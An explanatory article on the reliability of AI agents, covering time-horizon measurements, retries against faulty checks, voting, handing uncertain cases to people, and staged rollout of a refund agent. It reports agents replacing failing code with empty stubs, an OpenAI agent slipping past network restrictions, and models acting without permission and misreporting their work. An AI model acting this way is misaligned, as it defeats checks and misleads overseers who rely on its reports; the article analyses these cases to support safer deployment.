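A failure rate that falls as tasks get longer may not reflect what happens within a task. Suppose half the tasks of every length have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of eight hours. The agent then passes 58% of one-hour tasks, 36% of four-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, the eight-hour figure would be 36% squared, or 13%. The failure rate seems to decline with length, although it is constant within every task, because the tasks with the shorter half-life account for most of the early drop in the pass rate. The 50% horizon is 91 minutes and the 80% horizon is 20 minutes, or 0.22 times as long.

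Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that it undermines the later conclusion. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce METR's curve exactly. Mixtures with rising or falling rates can produce it too, so we can't tell from Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 whether the rates are constant, rising or falling.

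Repeated attempts can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, passing a one-hour task twice is as hard as passing a two-hour task once. If it rises during a task, passing the two-hour task is harder. In Zhao's model, the chance of passing a task of length t twice equals the chance of passing one of length 2^(1/k) · t once. Comparing the two success rates can therefore give an estimate of k, provided that attempts are independent and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

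Zhao applied this to METR's published attempts. Across 20 models on the newer suite, the median 1/k was 0.66, so passing a task twice was about as hard as passing one 1.6 times as long. No estimate he accepts as evidence had a 95% interval pointing to a falling rate. For the five strongest models on the older suite, the intervals pointed to a rising rate. They still did when he compared only attempts launched at different times, to avoid faults shared within a batch.

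The evidence for a rising rate is weaker on the newer suite. The rise appeared in three of the five strongest models that allowed the comparison between batches, and in none of ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed. Even a clear rise could mean either that errors build up during a task or that tasks taking a person twice as long are more than twice as hard for a model. Zhao argues that telling these explanations apart requires observing the same task at several lengths.

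### Execution without planning

A controlled experiment can also remove the need to plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the researchers named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Because the models were given the whole plan and all the knowledge they needed, any errors came from carrying out the plan.

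Larger models kept the running total correct for many more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. But accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, so the error rate was not constant. The length of the text alone did not account for the drop. When the researchers put mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards, and larger models still showed this effect. Models that reason before answering largely avoided it, and they could also carry out much longer sequences of steps in one turn.

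Keeping a running total is an extreme case of how errors add up, because nothing alerts the model to a mistake. In other tasks the model sometimes gets a chance to recover, such as when a booking system returns an error message.

A company can run a similar test on its own agent. A hotel guest might ask for new dates, then a different room type, then a refund of the difference, and then a corrected invoice. Staff can end the task after one, two or four of these requests and run each version many times. If the agent handles each request correctly 95% of the time and errors are independent, it should get all four right about 81% of the time (0.95^4). A clearly lower figure would suggest that early mistakes cause later ones or that the later requests are harder. Staff can check which by starting the agent from a correct record before each request.

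The 60 conference reservations don't need this kind of test if each can be moved separately. METR likewise treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The company should give the agent one reservation at a time, so a mistake with one guest doesn't carry over to the next.

### The latest horizons and evidence from real work

METR's tasks have become too short to measure the strongest models well. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of those tasks is longer than 30 hours, so there is little data to constrain the long end of the curve. Estimates at that end also depend heavily on which tasks are included. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours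 to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of machine-learning problems. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate changes from about 11 hours to more than 270 depending only on how cheating is treated.

The estimated trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human times changed the doubling time of the 50% horizon by less than 10%, whereas a consistent error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The individual estimates matter more to a company deciding whether to trust an agent with a four-hour job.

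In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

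Work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks still needed human intervention. If OpenAI counted 80% of such tasks as successes, the agents would have completed fewer than 40% alone.

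In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that its agents' 80% horizon on real research grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The data cover only four months at one company, and researchers may give agents harder work as they improve. Slower growth on real research is still plausible, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can grade them, while real work often depends on facts that nobody wrote down.

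A person who steps in may be correcting a mistake or supplying a missing fact, and the figure for OpenAI's agents doesn't separate the two. Only corrections count as failed steps in p^n. A company testing its own agent should record why and at which step a person intervened, so that it can improve the instructions when facts are missing and add a check at any step where mistakes recur.

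## Retrying, voting and declining to act

A system can be more reliable than a single attempt by its model, because the software around the model can retry a failed attempt, compare several attempts, or hand the request to a person. Each method works only under certain conditions, and a booking agent that changes live records doesn't automatically meet all of them.

### Retrying until a check accepts

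Retrying works best with a sound check, which never accepts a wrong result but may reject right ones. A program that verifies mathematical proofs is the standard example. If a model finds a valid proof in 1% of its attempts and the program accepts 90% of valid proofs, the system needs about 111 attempts on average to return a proof. A less reliable model would take more computing time, but every proof the system returned would still be valid.

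Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, note that false rejects do little harm in this setting, because the model can keep trying until the check accepts something. A check could in theory reject every right solution to a problem, but they are unsure whether this happens in practice. A proof checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong claim if someone has translated the original question wrongly, because it checks the proof only against the statement it receives.

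Most checks are not sound, and retrying against a faulty one has a limit that Stroebl and colleagues were early to set out. As before, p is the agent's success rate, and a and b are the chances that the check accepts a right and a wrong result. Each attempt ends in an accepted result with probability s = p·a + (1 − p)·b. If the system stops at the first acceptance and allows at most N attempts, then

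chance of returning a right result = (p·a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the share of accepted results that are right, and retrying doesn't change it. The earlier example check, with a = 90% and b = 5%, gives these results for an agent that succeeds 5% of the time:

| Attempts allowed | Returns a right result | Returns a wrong result | Returns nothing | Right results if b were zero |
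|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.8% | 90.8% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 18.7% | 19.7% | 61.6% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 41.7% | 44.0% | 14.4% | 60.2% |
| 50 | 48.3% | 51.0% | 0.8% | 90.0% |

However many attempts the system makes, slightly more than half of what it returns is wrong. With only a few retries, though, it does almost as well as it would with a sound check. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that the share of right results is lower than with a sound check by at most N times b, where N is the number of attempts and b is the rate at which the check wrongly accepts results. If the check wrongly accepts one result in 1,000, the difference after ten attempts is therefore at most one percentage point.

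When tasks vary in difficulty, allowing more attempts lowers the share of accepted results that are right. Suppose the agent succeeds 70% of the time on half of its tasks and 2% of the time on the other half. With one attempt per task, 91% of accepted results are right. With up to 20 attempts, only 67% are, because the easy tasks pass within the first few attempts and most later acceptances come from the hard ones.

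Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They used its original tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. One accepted program, which was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they missed the mistake.

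Weaker models produced more of these false accepts than stronger ones. For some weaker models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of retrying could make them as accurate as GPT-4o. The models are old now, but the same reasoning applies to any pair of models where the weaker one's accepted programs are correct less often than the stronger one's single attempts.

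The researchers then gave each right program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. When the penalty was four times that value, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they show, even though they counted computing as free. At a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. The limit varied considerably between models, and for some it was much higher when the penalty was small.

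### Newer evidence on faulty checks

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most studies of picking one result from many attempts still assume an accurate check, which is rare in practice. Several newer studies measure what happens without one.

In maths, *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) sorts problems by how many attempts a model needed before the check accepted one, and has human experts regrade a sample of the accepted answers. The more attempts a problem had needed, the larger the share of its accepted answers that were wrong. Language models that regraded the same answers underestimated how many were wrong. By the paper's formula, if a check accepts every right answer and 0.5% of wrong ones, about 4.5% of accepted answers are wrong on a problem where one attempt in ten passes, and about half are wrong on a problem where one in 100 passes.

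Coding agents often treat passing a test they run themselves as the signal to stop. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines 893 runs in which an agent reached its first passing test. In about half of them, the agent had run the file or module that contained the benchmark's hidden tests, yet 28% of the code changes in those runs failed the hidden tests. When the agent had run other tests from the project or only a script of its own, 40% failed.

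Continuing after first passing a self-test rarely helped. In one harness, 25–34% of the runs that passed did so with a faulty change, but only 2–6% later reached a correct one. This makes sense, since the agent can't tell from a passing test what is still wrong.

An agent that writes its own tests has an even weaker check. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran agent-written tests against 82,579 code changes from 619 tasks. With the best set-up, the tests failed on the original bug and passed on the reference fix in 59.29% of tasks, but they also accepted the other correct changes and rejected the incorrect ones in only 9.21%. Trying the tests on just the bug and its known fix would have made them look far better than they were.

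Tests written by people also let wrong changes through. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study that added tests to the SWE-bench coding benchmark and found 345 changes wrongly marked as passing. It recommends deliberately writing wrong solutions based on the shortcuts a model is likely to take, and keeping the tests that reject them.

A second model can also judge each result, but *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) calls this circular when checking is about as hard as the task itself. For example, checking a number that a model found in one of a million badly formatted PDFs means finding the table and reading it again. "Circular" is slightly too strong, because a second model can catch mistakes that it wouldn't make itself.

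For the same reason, asking one judge several times may help little. If a judge accepts 5% of wrong results at random, a majority vote over three verdicts accepts only 0.7% of them. If the judge accepts the same 5% every time, voting doesn't lower the error rate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* states formally that repeated verdicts on one result are not independent.

### Voting between attempts

Voting needs no check. The system makes several attempts and uses the answer that most of them give. If every attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability 3p² − 2p³:

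| One attempt | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

Voting returns the most common answer more often than a single attempt does, which raises accuracy if that answer is right and lowers it if it is wrong. The table covers the worst case, in which all wrong attempts give the same answer. If the wrong answers all differ, the right answer can win with far fewer than half the votes.

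On Thinkingbox-Bench, GPT-6 Astra always passed or always failed most of the 507 tasks, and voting would change few of those results. On the remaining 129 tasks, it passed about half of its attempts. If the success rates on those tasks are spread evenly around 50%, and wrong attempts tend to agree, voting would improve results on tasks above 50% roughly as much as it would worsen them on tasks below 50%.

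Shared mistakes cause a similar problem even at high success rates. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time, but half of its errors come from a sentence in the refund policy that it misreads on every attempt. It always fails 5% of requests and gets about 94.7% of the others right. Taking the majority answer from three attempts raises its overall success rate to 94.2%, compared with 97.2% if all its errors were independent. Voting would not improve the success rate at all if every error came from the misread sentence.

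Voting also requires answers that software can compare. Two correct refund messages may differ in every sentence, so a shop should instead compare the item, amount and card in each proposed refund.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to complete a task in which a single mistake would have counted as failure. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

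In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks and then failed almost completely as the number grew. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) finds that a build-up of small random errors, which voting can correct, fits the results on a version of this puzzle better than a breakdown in reasoning does.

Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer wins a step with probability

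1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error:

| Error rate per answer | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 98.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.6% |

The required vote lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs only slightly more voting on each step. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes, and the system made every move correctly.

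They also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, rather than repairing it. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. Discarding suspicious answers helped mainly by reducing shared errors. Without it, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than independent errors would produce. Even with it, one step needed 18 rounds of voting. No step in this puzzle is obviously harder than the others, so shared errors are likely to be more common in ordinary work, where some steps are.

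The result depends on the steps being short and known in advance. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. They could estimate the error rate from a random sample of steps before paying for the full run, and compare answers by exact match.

If each agent had to make many moves before a vote, their complete answers would rarely match. The expected cost grows in proportion to 1/p^(m−1), where p is the accuracy per move and m is the number of moves per agent. At 99.9% accuracy, giving each agent 100 moves raises the cost by about 10%, but giving each agent 10,000 moves multiplies it by about 22,000.

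A short computer program also solves the puzzle perfectly, as the researchers acknowledge. They chose the puzzle to test how well models carry out a known plan. They leave open whether all important problems can be split into such small steps.

Splitting the work into smaller tasks suits the 60 conference reservations but not the decision about whether one unhappy guest deserves a refund, because the next question there depends on the guest's last answer. The agent may also misread the policy in the same way on every attempt.

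### Handing over uncertain cases

A system can also reduce its errors by declining to act and passing a request to a person. The company then has to choose between handling more requests and making fewer mistakes. Suppose a booking agent receives 1,000 requests and gives a confidence for each that matches its real success rate:

| Confidence | Requests | Right | Share handled if the agent acts at this confidence or above | Error rate among handled requests |
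|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 594 | 60% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 200 | 180 | 80% | 3.3% |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 90% | 6.2% |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 100% | 11.6% |

The best threshold depends on how harmful a mistake is. If a right change is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −c, and handing over is worth 0, the agent should act only when its confidence is above c / (1 + c). With c = 4, the threshold is 80%, so the agent should handle the first two groups in the table. The threshold should be lower when staff time is expensive.

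A model's stated confidence often needs correcting before use. The company can run the agent on test tasks, group the attempts by stated confidence, and count how many in each group were correct. If the agent states 95% confidence on 200 test tasks but gets only 160 right, the system should treat "95%" as 80%. The company can then check the correction on a new set of tasks.

A system can also use agreement between attempts to decide whether to act or hand a request over. If an agent is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, three attempts all agree on the right answer 72.9% of the time and on the same wrong answer at most 0.1% of the time. Acting only when all three agree would bring the error rate below 0.2% on the requests the system acts on. If instead the agent always misreads the policy in the same way on 5% of requests, as in the voting example, the attempts agree on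 those requests too. The system therefore never hands them over, and about 6% of the unanimous answers are wrong.

The results that Li and colleagues published in 2026 show how much the trade can vary between models with nearly the same average:

| Tasks the agent attempts | Astra: share of tasks | Astra: pass rate | Kimi-K3: share of tasks | Kimi-K3: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 58.3% | 100% | 57.4% |
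| Only those it passed at least once | 71.0% | 82.1% | 93.9% | 61.1% |
| Only those it passed 20 times in 20 | 45.6% (231 tasks) | 100% | 13.4% (68 tasks) | 100% |

The last row counts only tasks passed on every attempt. Li and colleagues report a higher pass^20 for Kimi-K3, 17.6%, because their formula also gives partial credit for tasks with 18 or 19 passes.

The pass rates in the lower two rows are too high, because they depend on choosing the tasks after seeing the results. A live system has to recognise a difficult request before acting on it. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models state their confidence more accurately than older ones, which should help them do this.

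Tool problems appeared in nearly all of Astra's failures, so they may be a useful warning sign. But Li and colleagues classified only the failed attempts, so nobody knows how many successful attempts a rule such as "hand over after a tool error" would also stop.

Some failures happen without any visible tool problem. On average, 10.3% of a model's failures were changes that went through but left the records in the wrong state, and sometimes the agent still reported success. For o3-pro, an older OpenAI model, the share was 27.8%.

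### Why pass-or-fail grading rewards guessing

Training can make a model worse at declining to act. Under a pass/fail check, handing a case to staff scores 0, the same as sending money to the wrong card. A guess that is right 5% of the time scores 0.05 on average, which is more than the 0 for admitting uncertainty.

The training method described earlier turns this into a direct incentive to guess. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, one guesses correctly, four guess wrongly and three hand over. The correct guess gets a weight of +2.65, while the wrong guesses and the handovers each get −0.38. Thinkingbox-Bench also fails an agent that hands over a request because it is unsure, although it rewards an agent for escalating a case when the policy requires it.

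A developer can score wrong results lower than handovers, for example by giving +1 for a right result, 0 for a handover and −4 for a wrong result. A guess with a 5% chance of success then scores −3.75 on average, and guessing scores better than handing over only when the chance of success is above 80%, the same threshold as before. A large penalty could backfire early in training, when most attempts fail, because an agent that always hands over would score better than one that tries. It makes sense to add the penalty once the agent succeeds regularly, and to keep measuring how many solvable requests it hands over.

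### Trying a refund before committing it

Retrying and voting are safe only when a failed attempt does no harm. In Li and colleagues' tests, more than 80% of failed attempts had already used a tool that changes data, so on a live refund system, a second attempt would have started from damaged records or paid the customer twice.

In testing, a fresh copy of the records for every attempt prevents this. A company could use the same idea in service:

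1. **Collect the facts once.** The agent asks the customer for the order number and anything else it needs. A real customer won't repeat the conversation for every attempt.
2. **Work on a copy.** The agent makes its changes to copied records, with a stand-in for the payment service so that no money moves. The system can repeat this step from the same facts and compare the proposed changes.
3. **Check the changes.** A program confirms that the order belongs to this customer, that the refund doesn't exceed the amount paid, that it goes to the original card, and that no other record has changed.
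4. **Ask for confirmation.** The customer sees the exact amount and card, or the new dates and fee, before anything irreversible happens.
5. **Commit once.** The software confirms that the live records still match the copy, since another guest may have taken the room in the meantime. It then applies all the database changes or none, and gives the payment a unique number so that a repeated request can't pay it twice.

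If any step fails, the live records are unchanged or the payment number shows what has already happened, and a person can take over.

The third step is the weak point. The rules can catch a refund that is too large, but they may all pass a refund of the right size for an item that didn't qualify. The company should allow only one or two retries before handing over, because an agent that can keep trying until the rules accept something will sometimes find a wrong refund that they miss. Requiring two or three attempts to propose identical changes would catch many random slips, but not a policy that the agent always misreads. Li and colleagues built these parts to test agents, not to serve customers, so the company should measure how many refunds the procedure handles and how many are wrong.

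### Porting Bun against its old tests

Software projects can sometimes retry far more freely. Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was reporting on his employer's product.

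The original had 535,496 lines of code. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the translation at once, and it took 11 days in May. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

The main check was Bun's existing test suite. It is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions of Bun. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million individual comparisons. The agents worked through the failures until every test passed on all six platforms. Sumner reports that they skipped or deleted no tests, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were actually running.

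Besides the tests, at least two further copies of Claude checked each change for mistakes. They saw the change but not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught memory errors in code that compiled cleanly. Sumner also read much of the code himself.

When he asked for all the code to compile, the agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins instead of fixing the errors. He then changed the instructions and had the reviewers reject elaborate workarounds.

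Even so, the tests and reviewers missed 19 known regressions, which are things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Rust left out a necessary operation when building the release version, so a development server feature worked in test builds but failed for users. Sumner reports that his team has fixed all 19, and that the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one.

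Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has used the new version since June. Willison (2026) found the new version's number and the names of 563 Rust files in the copy of Claude Code on his computer. This supports the claim that the translation is in wide use, but doesn't show that it is free of further errors.

In the port, the old program defined the right behaviour, the tests recorded much of it, and a failed attempt changed nothing for users. Sumner merged the code before he was confident enough to release it, so his team had time to find and fix mistakes. Each live refund request, by contrast, is new, with no earlier program to show the right outcome, and a payment to the wrong card takes effect immediately.

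## Releasing the system and watching it in use

Nobody can undo a payment to the wrong card, so a company has to decide before release how many such mistakes it can accept. That number depends on what a mistake costs and what it costs to prevent one.

### Setting the required success rate from costs

Suppose a wrong refund costs a shop $200. A member of staff can review a proposed refund for $5 and catches 80% of the errors, so review prevents an average loss of $160 for each wrong refund. It pays for itself when the agent gets more than 5/160 of its refunds wrong, or about 3.1%. In general, reviewing every case pays when

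failure rate > r / (d · L)

where r is the cost of a review, d is the share of errors it catches and L is the loss from an error.

The shop can also leave refunds to its staff. If that costs $14 per refund, including the staff's own mistakes, and the agent costs $1 to run, the options compare like this:

| Agent's failure rate | Agent alone | Agent with review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.00 | $6.40 |
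| 3.1% | $7.25 | $7.25 |
| 10% | $21.00 | $10.00 |
| 20% | $41.00 | $14.00 |
| 30% | $61.00 | $18.00 |

With these costs, the agent needs a success rate of about 97% to work alone and 80% to work with review. Below 80%, the shop should keep the work with its staff.

The same rule can apply to groups of cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests sorted by confidence, the agent was wrong on 1% of the 600 cases where it was most confident and on 27.5% of the other 400. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost $9,640 in staff time and missed errors, while reviewing only those 400 would cost $7,600.

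The shop should also measure whether reviewers really catch 80% of errors, for example by slipping known errors in among the proposals. If busy reviewers catch only 40%, the threshold doubles to about 6.3%, and at a failure rate of 5%, review would cost more than it saved.

### When failures are rare but very costly

An agent with access to customer records could also make a much worse mistake, such as sending the whole guest list to a stranger. The table varies only the loss, keeping the $5 review and the 80% catch rate. Its last column shows how many attempts without a failure are needed to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below the threshold.

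| Loss from one failure | Review pays above | Failure-free attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1 in 32 | 95 |
| $20,000 | 1 in 3,200 | About 9,600 |
| $2 million | 1 in 320,000 | About 959,000 |

A company can run 95 attempts in an afternoon, but it is unlikely to run 959,000 and check every result. The calculation also understates how much the largest losses matter, because it treats a 1-in-320,000 chance of losing $2 million as equivalent to losing $6.25, even though a small hotel might not survive a $2 million loss.

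Limiting the damage is usually more practical. If the payment service blocks refunds above $200 and daily totals above $5,000, the agent can't exceed those amounts however badly it fails. If the agent can open only the record of the guest it is talking to, it can't send anyone the whole list.

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Engineers met this problem decades ago in aircraft and other systems where a failure can kill people. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Even then, a single failure would give only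 a poor estimate of the failure rate.

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as testers removed bugs. On that trend, reaching the required rate would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 1.3 years. A booking agent has some of this advantage because a company can run many copies at once. But each attempt takes far longer than a tenth of a second, and somebody has to work out the right result for every test request.

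Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a perfect test record is worth. For an observer with no other knowledge of the system, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing, after a time t₀ without failures, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If we count bookings instead of hours, an agent that has handled 1,000 without a failure has a 91% chance of handling the next 100 without one, a 50% chance for the next 1,000, and a 9% chance for the next 10,000. Knowing that the same developer's earlier products worked well improves these odds, but not dramatically, as Littlewood and Strigini show.

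Their result also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the software stays the same. After a fix, part of the old record no longer counts, because the fix may have added a new fault. This is a serious limitation for AI agents because their models and instructions change every few months.

### Moving from proposals to payments

Since tests can't settle the matter, the company can let the agent do more only as evidence from real requests accumulates. The numbers below are for the $200 refund:

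| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on | Signal to move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | Draft refunds and booking changes for staff to carry out | At most two wrong proposals in 200, none of them serious | Any serious error: stop and find the cause |
| Reversible actions | Hold a room, open a ticket, change a date | The same standard on 200 new cases, and proof that staff can undo the changes in time | Four or more errors in a weekly audit of 100 cases, or a change that staff couldn't undo |
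| Irreversible actions | Send refunds up to a fixed limit | For a higher limit, several months of audits below the threshold | The same audit result, or one refund to the wrong person |

If the agent makes two errors in 200 cases, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3.1%. During the proposal stage, staff should decide some cases before they see the agent's answer, since a plausible draft can lead them to repeat the agent's mistake.

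The audit rule is a compromise between false alarms and missed changes. An agent that fails 1% of the time will produce four or more errors by chance in about one week a year. If its failure rate rises to 5%, the rule has about a 74% chance of detecting the change in any given week.

Some actions only look reversible. If the agent releases a guest's room before securing the new one, somebody else may book the old room within minutes. The software should hold the new room first.

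Instructions alone shouldn't separate the stages. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested prompts that tell the model to make reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check in before irreversible or destructive actions. This advice is sensible, but a model may not always follow it. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released first to selected security partners, stayed within its bounds 99.93% of the time in one test, up from 94.49% for its predecessor. The newer rate still means seven violations in 10,000 attempts. During the first two stages, the agent should have no access to the refund tool.

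Moving back also has to be fast. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but stopping the run took about another two and a half hours. A refund agent that handles 60 cases an hour would handle 150 more in that time. The alarm should therefore automatically suspend the agent's permission to pay refunds, and staff can decide afterwards whether the alarm was justified.

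### OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

The agent in that incident was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September the company announced it had shelved the release. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

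Jain said the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult, but that a more persistent model may also push past a limit. A booking agent, for example, might respond to a blocked refund by looking for another way to send the money. A company that measures only completed requests would count this as progress. It should also count actions that nobody authorised and requests that the agent gave up on unnecessarily.

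OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The company had recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them, before using the new model more widely inside the company.

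The delay doesn't seem to have solved everything. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report, in which the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so it may behave worse in use than its results suggest.

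Incomplete reports also weaken human review. If the agent couldn't open the refund policy and doesn't report the failure, the reviewer sees a confident proposal and has less reason to look further. Reviewers should see the log of tool calls next to the agent's report.

### Why the tested system may not be the one in use

A model's name doesn't fully identify the system that customers will use. Several companies may offer the same model on their own servers, and each may set it up differently. A provider can store the model's numbers with less precision to save memory, cut off long replies, or convert tool calls into the wrong format. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own benchmarks, found that both the provider and the harness change the scores of the same model. *ShellBench* also found that the harness had a large effect for some models.

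Small faults of this kind matter more in long tasks. Suppose a provider cuts off 1% of replies, each action needs one reply, and a cut-off reply ruins the attempt. With 8.8 actions per hotel task, about 8% of tasks would fail for this reason alone. An agent that failed 2% of tasks in testing would fail about 10% in use, well above the threshold for review.

Results can also vary when the provider and settings stay the same. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two are added first. A shared server handles requests from several customers in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the model's additions. If two next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks,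 and the rest of the attempt then differs too. Different chips and software versions can have the same effect. Setting the model's randomness to zero therefore doesn't guarantee identical output.

The company should run its final tests at both busy and quiet times, through the provider and harness it will use after release. It should also record the model version, provider, harness, instructions and tool versions with every live case. Otherwise, when failures increase, nobody will be able to tell what changed.

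### Tests to rerun after an update

An update can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise by default than earlier models, so an instruction to be brief that was written for an older model might now make an agent leave out the cancellation fee. The software interface also changed, and OpenAI now drops the model's stored reasoning from any earlier turns of a conversation that an app edits.

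OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on an October update to two existing models, covers a broad set of tests. They include obeying restrictions, resisting instructions hidden in text the model reads, handling a broken search tool, and performance in cases that users had flagged. A company with one agent can choose its tests by what has changed:

| What changed | What to rerun |
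|---|---|
| Model version | Everything, with repeated attempts at each task |
| Provider or server settings | Repeated attempts at a sample of tasks, including the longest ones |
| Harness, instructions or tools | Tasks that use the changed part, tool faults, and requests the agent must refuse |
| Refund or booking policy | The answer keys first, then every task the policy affects |
| The check | Known right results and deliberately wrong ones |

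Tasks that the old version passed every time should get the most attempts, because staff have probably stopped watching that kind of request. Every run should also include past requests that failed in live use. Running a small fixed set of tasks daily can also reveal a change that the provider didn't announce.

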